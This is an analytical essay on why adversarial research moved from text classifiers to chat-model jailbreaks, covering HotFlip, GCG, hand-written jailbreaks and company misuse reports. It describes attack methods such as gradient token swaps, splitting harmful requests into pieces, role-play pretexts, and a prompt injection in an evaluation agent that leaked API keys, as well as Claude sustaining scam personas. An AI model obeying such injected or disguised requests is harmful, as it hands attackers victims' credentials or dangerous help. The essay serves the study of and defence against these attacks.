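The argument for better methods starts from the fact that later attacks built on earlier research. HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues presented in 2018, attacked document classifiers. One of those colleagues, Daniel Lowd, had earlier studied how spammers pad their messages with harmless words.

HotFlip provided a cheap estimate of what happens when an attacker swaps one token for another. A token is a character, a word or part of a word that the model treats as one unit. The model represents each token as a list of numbers with one entry for every token in its vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Let L be the loss, a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal, and let g(v) be the rate at which L changes as the entry for token v increases. Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry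 from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so

change in L ≈ g(b) − g(a)

For example, if g(a) is 0.3 and g(b) is −0.9, the estimated drop in loss from the swap is 1.2. This first-order estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate between the two tokens. That is rarely true, so the loss may fall by much less or even rise.

Using g is attractive because it is fast. One backward pass through the network gives g for every vocabulary token at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this covers about 640,000 possible swaps, whereas TextFooler has to submit each candidate to the model separately. But computing g requires the model's weights.

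In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to find universal triggers, short strings of tokens that cause the same kind of failure when added to almost any input. They attacked classifiers and question-answering programs, and also got GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text it receives, to produce racist text. Wallace also worked on AutoPrompt (2020), which used the estimate for a harmless purpose, finding wording that gets a language model to perform tasks such as sentiment analysis.

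The best-known attack of 2023, GCG, is an adjusted version of AutoPrompt. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. One of them, Kolter (2023), acknowledges in a talk about the work, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that HotFlip and AutoPrompt had used the same kind of gradient.

The inherited methods failed on chat models, so this ancestry doesn't show that better methods caused the shift. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found existing text attacks too weak to test such models properly. Even on GPT-2, the better of two attacks missed nearly 90% of the solutions that a brute-force search had found. A month later, Zou and colleagues needed a stronger optimiser, which succeeded on 88% of a set of target texts, compared with 25% for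 AutoPrompt.

The stronger method therefore arrived after chat models had become a target, which suggests that the target prompted researchers to develop it. Zou and colleagues call the method fairly straightforward and describe its main difference from AutoPrompt as a "seemingly minor change". They suspect that nobody had done this before partly because of habits from research on text classifiers. Attacks on classifiers had to stay close to the original text, since a string of nonsense has no correct label for the classifier to get wrong. Zou and colleagues think this outlook may still have influenced researchers who turned to language models.

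If Zou and colleagues are right, the rule about staying close to the original did more harm than its critics claimed, since it also steered researchers away from the kind of search that later worked. But they offer this as a guess, and the universal triggers of 2019 are evidence against it. Those triggers were often nonsense, so some NLP researchers had already abandoned the rule. A change that looks minor in hindsight also may not have been obvious to anyone in 2020.

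### Researchers needed a model that refused

HotFlip's estimate requires a model's weights, so better methods depended on open models. Researchers could download such models long before ChatGPT, including BERT from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, but neither was trained to refuse requests. Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and in March other developers released Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. Both of the 2023 papers on attacking chat models used Vicuna.

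Vicuna was a good stand-in for ChatGPT because its developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Carlini calls it an "unintended ChatGPT surrogate" in *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, the slides for a 2023 talk. Zou and colleagues prepared attacks on open models and then tried them on commercial ones. For 86.6% of forbidden requests, at least one attack text worked on GPT-3.5. The figure was nearly half for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacks did so well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

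Open weights let researchers outside the companies study jailbreaks systematically and still draw conclusions about products. Users were jailbreaking ChatGPT before LLaMA came out, so open weights are not why people began to attack chat models.

### People wrote jailbreaks by hand first

Users began getting around ChatGPT's refusals within days of its release. They wrote in ordinary language, often with a cover story or a request for role play, and shared what worked. The attack method GCG appeared almost eight months later. These attacks were already widespread by then, so better methods don't explain how the shift began.

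Methods had moved backwards in one respect, from automatic synonym attacks to attacks that, according to Mozes and colleagues, "require a substantially larger amount of human intervention". People carried out the newer attacks despite the extra effort.

Even the automated work of 2023 relied partly on human ingenuity. Kolter recounts that the search, which started from meaningless symbols, sometimes arrived at a phrase people already knew as a jailbreak. When the automatic attack failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one member of the team reworded them by hand, in at most 30 seconds each, and got almost all of them to work. The rewording was used together with the automatic attack, so it might not have succeeded alone. Still, these results give little support to the idea that researchers had been waiting for a better optimiser.

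The optimiser gave researchers a way to measure jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues remark that people had collected many anecdotes about hand-written jailbreaks, but that these were difficult to study scientifically. An automatic attack can run on hundreds of requests and several models under the same conditions. Zou and colleagues used 388 requests to test how well their attacks carried over to other models, which would not have been possible with a collection of screenshots.

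This may be why jailbreaks became a large topic at machine learning conferences as well as a pastime. Zou, Wang and colleagues write that their method in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* set off a "gold rush" of research and that other papers cited it more than 400 times in under a year. They make this claim on the website of Gray Swan, an AI security company that several of them founded and that has an obvious interest in this version of events. The citations show that many researchers found the method useful, but not that they would otherwise have worked on something else. On the same page, they also give the rival explanation that few machine learning systems before language models let the public supply the input directly, and that "all of this changed" once millions of people were using systems that did.

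### A rule to break

Safety training explains another part of the shift, because a jailbreak needs a refusal to overcome. Once a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, anybody can try to get past the refusals and see immediately whether they have succeeded. Kolter says the refusals are weak because the model learns from vast amounts of internet text, including harmful material, and the developer's later training has "plastered over" that knowledge without erasing it.

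Because chat models refuse some requests, researchers also no longer had to show that an altered text keeps its original label. Zou and colleagues, who call this threat model "substantially more clear-cut", point out that no rewording of a forbidden request should produce the forbidden answer. The attacker may therefore add any text, readable or not, and nobody has to judge whether the result resembles an original.

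This threat model defines what the attacker may submit much more clearly than what counts as success. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both of the 2023 papers, stresses this difficulty in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Success is easy to define for image classifiers, because the model either gives the original label or it doesn't. But nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise.

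The 2023 papers had to use substitute tests of whether an attack had succeeded. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a certain rude word or phrase. An attack therefore passed even if Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help. The researchers found fewer than ten such cases, so the effect on their results was small. Zou and colleagues had to guard against a different false success, in which the added text made the model answer a harmless request instead of the forbidden one. Researchers still had to ask whether meaning was preserved, but now about the model's answer rather than the altered text.

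Safety training probably would not have been enough to draw people to attacking language models without a popular product. If a laboratory trained a model to refuse requests but never released it, only its own staff could jailbreak it. Some attacks also don't depend on safety training, since a prompt injection can break a rule that an operator wrote into the model's instructions.

### How much did the output matter?

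Capability is the hardest of the five explanations to assess because it can mean several things. The leading researchers of 2023 did not believe the strongest version, that models had become so capable that a jailbreak gave criminals real help. Kolter demonstrated a jailbreak that produced instructions for starting a car without its key, then said he had no idea whether they were correct. He said that anyone could look up such things on the internet, and that at that point it was "just not that big a deal". Carlini and colleagues got a small model to give advice on murder and judged the advice poor.

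Zou and colleagues suggest that extracting forbidden content became a reasonable goal only when sufficiently powerful models appeared. This fits the dates better if "powerful" means useful enough for millions of people to want the models. If it meant capable of dangerous output, the field would have started later than it did. Capability in this sense led to attacks mainly through products, because a useful model attracts users and some of them test its limits.

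A sixth explanation is that researchers were also thinking about future models. In a set of slides, Carlini answers the question "Why do we care?" with the 2023 public statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The accompanying paper notes that some alignment researchers fear an existential risk from advanced models. If they are right, a single successful attack on such a model could be devastating. This concern applies even if nobody has a reason to attack a chatbot today.

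The paper also complicates the idea that chat products finally gave researchers a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues write that for the most part they are "not concerned with any particular practical adversary". They wanted to find the worst behaviour that any input could cause, and they compare this to testing a self-driving car in hostile conditions even if no attacker would try to crash it. The older research was defended as stress testing in the same way, but by the time of this paper, which helped to turn attention to chat models, real people were already doing what it studied.

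### Why Carlini and Kolter returned to the subject

Several talks give a more personal account of what changed. Carlini had attacked image classifiers for years and broken many published defences. He ends his 2023 slides with the simplest form of the product explanation, that the security of something no one uses doesn't matter and the security of something everyone uses "matters a lot".

The question of what is missing from earlier work also appears twice in the slides, where the first answer is "the science" and the second is "the adversary". The second answer is too ambiguous to support an argument about synonym attacks, because it comes at the start of the part about attacking aligned models and the slides don't identify the earlier work.

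His later statements are less ambiguous. In *Computer security in the age of large language models*, Carlini (2023) recalls that five years earlier he thought his research was meant to improve safety "in some distant future". He says this is no longer the case and expects companies to deploy machine learning on a massive scale within a few years. According to notes that Cakar, a Harvard student, took on a guest lecture there, Carlini jokingly defined the adversarial machine learning of the past as the art of inventing adversaries to write papers about problems that don't exist. According to the notes, security matters now because language models are everywhere.

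According to *The security of LLMs*, Vaudano's notes on a lecture at Berkeley, Carlini claimed on one slide that despite several thousand papers there were "basically no attacks", and that GPT-4 would have been identical if the field had never existed. Carlini thinks security research matters if it changes the behaviour of people who don't care about security. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini says developers leave out defences largely because attacks that work in academic settings don't seem practical.

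At first, attacks on chat models barely passed this test either. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication. As far as Kolter could tell, the companies responded only by blocking the exact text that appeared in a news article. He also noticed that ChatGPT briefly began to interrupt its own answers, as if OpenAI had added a moderation system, then stopped. He guessed that the system had interfered with ordinary use and wasn't worth keeping.

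The response to jailbreaks later became more substantial. In the Harvard lecture, Carlini described a defence in which separate classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs. Cakar notes that it runs on every query to models such as Claude Opus 4, so a company was now paying for extra computation because of jailbreaks. This fits Carlini's view that attacks on language models became central because the models were deployed.

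Kolter tells a similar story with a different emphasis. He had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and "thought I was finally out", he said, before the new work pulled him back in. He was less worried about chatbots than about larger systems in which a language model reads untrusted material and can act on it, because anyone who can get text into such a system can try to take control of it. He thought defending a chatbot was probably not worthwhile, but that developers needed to invest heavily in defences against prompt injection. He cared about how people were starting to use language models, including uses beyond chat.

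These accounts are good evidence of what motivated two influential researchers, but they are not independent. Carlini and Kolter wrote the GCG paper together, and most of the talks are by Carlini, so they repeat many of the same points. People also tend to make their reasons sound neater in hindsight. Even so, two experts who had good reason to credit their own methods gave much of the credit to deployment.

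### Five cases that separate the causes

ChatGPT combined several possible causes, so we can't tell from it alone which ones mattered. Earlier episodes had some of these causes without the others. The entries in the table are judgments, and a few are debatable.

| Case | Automated method | Product open to the public | Safety training | Capable output | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | No | Yes, for less than a day | No, only filters | No | No |
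| GPT-2 triggers (2019) | Yes | No | No | Barely | Yes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Not without weights | Restricted | No | Partly | No |
| Prompt injection (September 2022) | No | Yes, on a small scale | Not needed | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Not until 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until 2023 |

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages, in some cases by asking it to repeat what they wrote. Tay got plenty of press coverage, but no lasting research field grew up around it. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, so researchers had nothing left to attack, and nobody had come to depend on it. Tay is therefore only weak evidence against the explanation that deployed products made attacks on language models central, since a product probably has to last before it can support a field of research.

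In the opposite case, Wallace and colleagues used an automatic method and full access to GPT-2's weights to find triggers that made the model produce racist text, three years before ChatGPT. But GPT-2 was a research model, not part of a service that people used every day. It had also not learned to refuse anything, so the triggers made offensive output more likely but did not bypass any restriction. Later work, including AutoPrompt, followed from the paper, but language models did not become the main focus of research on text attacks.

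GPT-3 was much more capable. OpenAI offered it through a developer API from June 2020, kept a waiting list until November 2021, and did not publish the weights. Outsiders therefore could not use HotFlip's estimate on it, and many could not use the model at all. No wave of attacks comparable to the one in 2022 followed. That fits the product explanation and the open-weights explanation equally well, and GPT-3 at first had no trained refusals to overcome, so this case rules out little except the idea that capability was enough.

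Prompt injection is more informative. In September 2022, Twitter users found that they could make bots built on GPT-3 abandon their assigned task and post something else. The programmer Simon Willison named the trick that month, and a paper by Perez and Ribeiro, which Mozes and colleagues cite, came out in November, about two weeks before ChatGPT. The users overrode the bot owner's instructions in plain English, with no optimiser and no access to the model's weights. So a small public product and a model that could follow instructions were enough to start a new kind of attack.

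Automated attack methods and open weights were neither sufficient nor necessary to start the shift toward attacks on language models. Researchers had both when they found the GPT-2 triggers, but GPT-2 was not a chat product, did not refuse requests and produced little useful output, and public attacks did not grow quickly. They did in the first months of ChatGPT, a product that refused some requests and produced useful output, even though its weights were unpublished and no automated method worked against it at first.

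This leaves products, safety training and capability as explanations, which the five cases can't fully separate. None of the cases is a chat model with millions of users and no refusals, which would show how much of the interest came from having a rule to break. Prompt injection suggests that people would still have attacked such a model's instructions. Attacks on Perspective suggest that a live target isn't enough, since that service faced abusive commenters from 2017 and never drew the same attention. But Perspective worked in the background, and most commenters presumably never knew they were dealing with it.

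The shift most plausibly began with a product that large numbers of people could talk to directly, and only because the model was capable enough to keep them interested. Safety training shaped many of the attacks. Open models and better optimisers then allowed academic researchers to measure the kinds of attacks that the public had been trying for fun.

### What publication counts can show

If products caused the shift, papers on attacking language models should have multiplied after November 2022. The available counts are poorly suited to testing this. Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, and in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he mentions more than nine thousand such papers in ten years. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list.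 That total covers every kind of input, including images and sound, so it can't show how many researchers moved from classifiers to chat models.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It analyses 932 papers from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026 on attacks on language models and their safety, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The collection starts after ChatGPT's release, so it has no earlier period to compare with, and it draws on a database explicitly about attacks.

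Mozes and colleagues counted how many of the papers they reviewed had passed peer review, and the count gives a small clue about how new the topic was in 2023.

| Subject of the papers | Papers | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from language models | 36 | 27 |
| Prevention measures | 42 | 20 |
| Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection | 15 | 3 |

Peer review takes months, so the low share for vulnerabilities suggests that most of that work was very recent. But the sample is small, and the reviewers chose the papers from their own knowledge of the field.

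A better test would count papers on attacking text classifiers and papers on attacking chat models separately for each year, and divide each count by the number of NLP papers published that year. Dividing would account for the growth of the whole field. If papers on attacks doubled while papers on language models tripled, attacks would have become less central. The classifier papers would serve as a comparison group. If they rose as fast as the chat model papers after 2022, the cause was probably growing interest in security generally, rather than something specific to chat models.

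Such counts could still mislead, because a paper posted in early 2023 may describe work that began before ChatGPT, and one about an older attack may add a paragraph on chatbots to seem current. Later growth may also have a different cause from the initial burst, since researchers keep working on a problem that remains unsolved. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, notes that attackers given ten tries could still carry out prompt injections about half the time, by the developers' own figures. The lack of a solution helps to explain why the subject stayed central but does little to explain how it became so.

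LLaMA appeared in February 2023 and GCG in July, so neither can explain the jailbreaks of December 2022. But ChatGPT's large public audience, its trained refusals and its ability to hold a useful conversation all appeared on the same day, so even a perfect count of papers by month couldn't show which of them caused the rise.

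## Whether jailbreak research has a better threat model

If real attackers drew researchers to chat models, the attacks in research papers should resemble real ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see how people misuse their models, and by 2026 they had published enough case studies to compare the two. The resemblance is closer than it was in research on film reviews, but real attackers rely much more on lying and persistence than on automated methods.

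### The attacker may type anything

| Question | Attack on a film review classifier | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What is the starting text? | A review that the classifier labels correctly | None |
| What limits the input? | A similarity threshold | Nothing |
| What counts as success? | The label changes | The model produces something harmful |
| Who decides? | A program that compares two labels | A person or another model that reads the answer |

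Jailbreak research dropped the restrictions on attackers that critics of synonym attacks had found hardest to justify. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme for attacks on image classifiers, a jailbreak belongs in the last category, where the attacker can use any input, as a thief can when trying to unlock a stolen phone.

As Zou and colleagues had pointed out, a forbidden answer stays forbidden however the user asks for it, so the input needs no limit. But some inputs are too trivial to count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user already had it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that there is no universal standard for which prompts are valid attacks. A reasonable standard would require that the attacker end up with something new.

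### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Position*, by Carlini, Florian Tramèr (who had worked on the ad-blocker study) and two others, argues that research on attacking language models studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. It warns that another decade of this research may bring no meaningful progress.

No formula captures what "harmful" means, as Carlini has stressed elsewhere, and a person without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. That would have been pointless against a classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

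Because there is no formula for harm, automated searches must optimize a stand-in, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. According to Rando and colleagues, people working by hand still find stronger attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore cannot rely on a program to find the worst case.

Jailbreak evaluations usually use another language model as a judge. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it is useless. A judge can also overrate a defence. If a developer filters a chat model's answers with a program much like the judge, the filter removes the answers that the judge would have flagged. The defence then scores almost perfectly, even if both programs miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results as hard to reproduce as they were on Perspective.

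The comparison with past research works better for images than for text, because text attacks were never defined as precisely as image attacks. A program could compute TextFooler's success rate, but the number meant little until people had checked whether the altered reviews kept their meaning.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers are finally working on real security instead of toy problems. They partly agree, writing that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem can be valuable if the potential harm is "clear and immediate". For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, and they want every paper to state which of the two aims it has. Chen and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2022.

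On this view, having an attacker matters more than having a precisely defined game in security research, while precision matters more in science. A paper serves neither purpose well if it raises the success rate on requests that nobody would bother to make, as scored by an unreliable judge.

### A guarantee that covered the wrong attacker

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned early on that researchers might repeat a mistake from image research. For a decade, people had proposed defences for image models without testing them rigorously enough, and others had then broken them, often with existing attacks.

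One defence appeared only a month after GCG, the automatic jailbreak method of Zou and colleagues. It cuts a user's message into every possible piece and uses a second model to check whether any piece is a harmful request. One of the pieces is always the original request without the attacker's additions. So if the second model recognises 90% of harmful requests without added text, the defence will catch at least 90% of them whatever text the attacker adds.

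That reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the attacker has to state a harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues reworded a harmful request to sound harmless and relied on the added text for the rest. The second model flagged neither part, and the chat model began a harmful answer. They give only one successful example, so we don't know how often this works, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the request. The best defence for handwritten digits had failed in the same way when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background, which the standard rules did not allow.

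To make tests comparable, Schwinn and colleagues list six things that a threat model for chat models should specify:

- the developer's standing instructions to the model
- how much of the input the attacker controls
- whether the attacker can use images or sound as well as text
- what output the attacker wants
- how many tokens the attacker may change
- whether the attack works on words or directly on the numbers that represent them inside the model

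The list would prevent much confusion, but none of its six questions is about who the attacker is or what they gain. A jailbreak paper could answer all six and still have the gap that critics found in the older work.

### What the companies have seen

Google published its first detailed account of misuse in January 2025. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its chat model Gemini, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. They asked for ordinary help more often than they tried to get around the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that one group tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts to get code for a tool that floods websites with traffic. Google said its safeguards restricted such content.

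Other attackers ask for less at a time. Russian-speaking users whom OpenAI caught in 2025 requested malware step by step after direct requests failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers romance scams, other fraud, and covert political campaigns.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that malicious users, like other users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. Some hackers linked to China used the simplest kind of jailbreak, falsely claiming to be security experts so that Gemini would help them look for flaws in routers.

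Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most detail, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists five of them.

| Who | What they wanted | How they dealt with the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An app studio in China | Payments from people chatting with fake dating profiles | Presented the deception as ordinary role play |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work between sessions |
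| A user linked to a Chinese police academy | A plan for controlling ten named citizens | Asked again after a refusal |
| A hacker in Iran | Software to spy on Iranians | Broke the work into harmless-looking tasks |
| A platform serving virologists | Help with research on altering a dangerous virus | Sent refused requests to another company's model |

Anthropic does not claim that the virologists intended harm. The motives in the other four rows are clear enough that no one needed to invent them.

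The dating fraud shows that a successful attacker may have little need for a jailbreak. In two weeks, more than 4,700 artificial personas based on Anthropic's model Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Within a single conversation, the instructions looked like those of any companion app, so Claude had little reason to refuse.

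In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the user had divided the job into pieces. Many jailbreak tests use openly harmful requests, like those in the 2023 AdvBench, so they measure how well a model resists requests that a careful attacker avoids. Research on role play and divided requests fits the cases described here well. None of these cases involved optimised strings like those GCG produces.

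One group of attackers does behave like researchers. These are companies that covertly copy a competitor's model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent distillation attempts by private companies. Anthropic then described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including one by Alibaba that involved more than 151 million exchanges in about three months. One laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most techniques failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

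The attacker searches systematically, guided only by what the model returns, and reuses the results. Lowd and Meek had modelled spammers who test word lists in the same way, but had no evidence that any spammer did so. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues imagined a rival company copying a translation service to save money, and this kind of attacker also turned out to be real.

The case studies are a skewed sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not typical. A company can describe only the misuse it detects, so undetected jailbreaks are missing. The companies also have reasons to stress their vigilance and, in the case of distillation, the misconduct of competitors. They rarely say what share of misuse involves a jailbreak. Even so, the case studies are records of real attackers with known aims, and research on film reviews never had such records.

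### Does the jailbreak add anything?

Gilmer and colleagues asked why anyone would alter a stop sign subtly when they could knock it over. One could likewise ask why anyone would jailbreak a chat model when a search engine gives the same answer. Google (2023) built this objection into its bug reward rules. It pays outsiders who report flaws, but not for getting a harmful answer out of its AI products if that answer is already available online.

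The objection can be made exact. Let V be what the restricted model's help is worth to an attacker, V₀ what the best freely available help is worth, p the chance that the jailbreak works and c the cost of trying it. An attacker who can fall back on the alternative after failing should try the jailbreak only if

p(V − V₀) > c

If a web page has the same information, no jailbreak is worth any effort. Suppose instead that the model's answer is worth $100 to the attacker, the best alternative is worth $90, and the jailbreak works half the time. The attacker should then spend at most $5 on it. If a more capable model's answer is worth $300 and the alternative doesn't improve, the limit rises to $105. These invented figures show why the objection that attackers can find the information elsewhere may hold for one model but not for its successor.

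The strongest alternative is often an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers without a company monitoring their use. Its safety training offers little protection from someone who has the weights. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta by altering the numbers that represent words inside it. The model began complying with every request in a standard set, after about nine steps on average, though it sometimes then repeated itself uselessly. This attack can't be used on ChatGPT through its ordinary interface, but an open-weight model may be enough for someone who only wants propaganda or abuse.

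Attackers' choices give mixed evidence about the size of the gap between V and V₀. Many used stolen credentials, false identities or resellers to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so they evidently thought it better than what they could get freely. But most of that effort went into getting access, and much of what they then did was ordinary programming. When Claude refused the virologists' requests, the platform's developer found it easier to send them to a more permissive model than to argue, so the alternative was apparently good enough for those requests.

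OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) supports the same conclusion. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, yet the operators of two campaigns used ChatGPT. It refused to write personal attacks on a dissident but wrote many of the political comments they wanted. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified drew little or no visible engagement. A jailbreak would probably have added little, since the operators could already get enough text but lacked readers.

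### Planning for attackers who don't exist yet

Developers reply that they can't wait for damage to occur before acting. A jailbreak that yields nothing useful today may work on a later model that knows much more, and defences take time to build. Rando and colleagues argue that although newer models may resist typical attacks better, most still produce harmful output under some attack, and a rare success matters more as models become more capable.

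Biology is the best case for this reply. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this with confidence about its current models, so it restricts what they will discuss. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu spent weeks using older, weaker Claude models because the filters blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. If so, getting past the filter on a stronger model could have made a real difference, and there is good reason to pay people to find ways through it before someone else does. However, Anthropic made this estimate itself and has an interest in believing that its filters work.

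Attackers are also becoming better equipped. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This is an automated search against a classifier, guided by little more than the classifier's verdict, although the target was a malware detector rather than a chat model. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had reasonably doubted that ordinary attackers could manage anything so elaborate. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from the rest, and that how attackers organise the work between AI systems matters more.

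Used loosely, the reply that future attackers might need a method would excuse any attack. Researchers who fooled film review classifiers could have said the same. Gilmer and colleagues allowed for future threats but asked for at least a rough sketch of one. For biology, Anthropic can name the ability it fears, the filter meant to block it and people who have tried to get around its controls, but nobody can name the equivalents for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear.

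### When the user is the victim

Prompt injection against agents has the clearest threat model. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, run programs or send messages. If someone emails an agent instructions to forward its owner's private files and the agent obeys, the sender gets the files and the owner is the victim. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and any victim is someone outside the conversation.

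Anthropic documents a real attack of this kind from its 2026 investigations. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies began targeting the AI industry, including a company that ran an automated system for evaluating AI. The attacker planted malicious instructions in that system, which caused it to reveal the credentials it held. These included API keys (codes that let software use a paid service) for models from several AI providers.

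The attacker then used the stolen keys to keep attacking that company and to attack others. A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about thirty AI companies in about four days, using small variations on one method that had already worked. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which the attacker never got. Anthropic also saw several other attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from companies that resell access to AI models.

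In this incident, the questions that were awkward for film reviews have clear answers. The attacker wanted money and access, and the victims were the company and its suppliers' paying customers. Stolen keys can be sold, and they let the thief run further attacks at the owner's expense that look like the owner's activity. Success is also easy to define, because the keys either leave the system or don't. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and measurable, although a realistic test requires a working agent with real tools, which takes substantial resources to build. They add that attackers mostly write the instructions by hand, and that this often works.

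The attacker had alternatives to injection. Thieves most often get keys that customers have carelessly left in public code or apps, and one criminal searched 1.8 million Android apps for such secrets. But searching finds only exposed keys, while an injection can reach credentials that the owner has kept private, because the agent already has permission to use them.

The planted text needs to look innocent only if a person might read it before the agent does. An automated evaluation system may have no human reader, so the attacker could presumably state the instructions openly. If an email's recipient opens it before asking an agent to deal with it, the attacker has a reason to hide the instructions. Invisible characters, which did little to justify research on synonyms, then become useful again.
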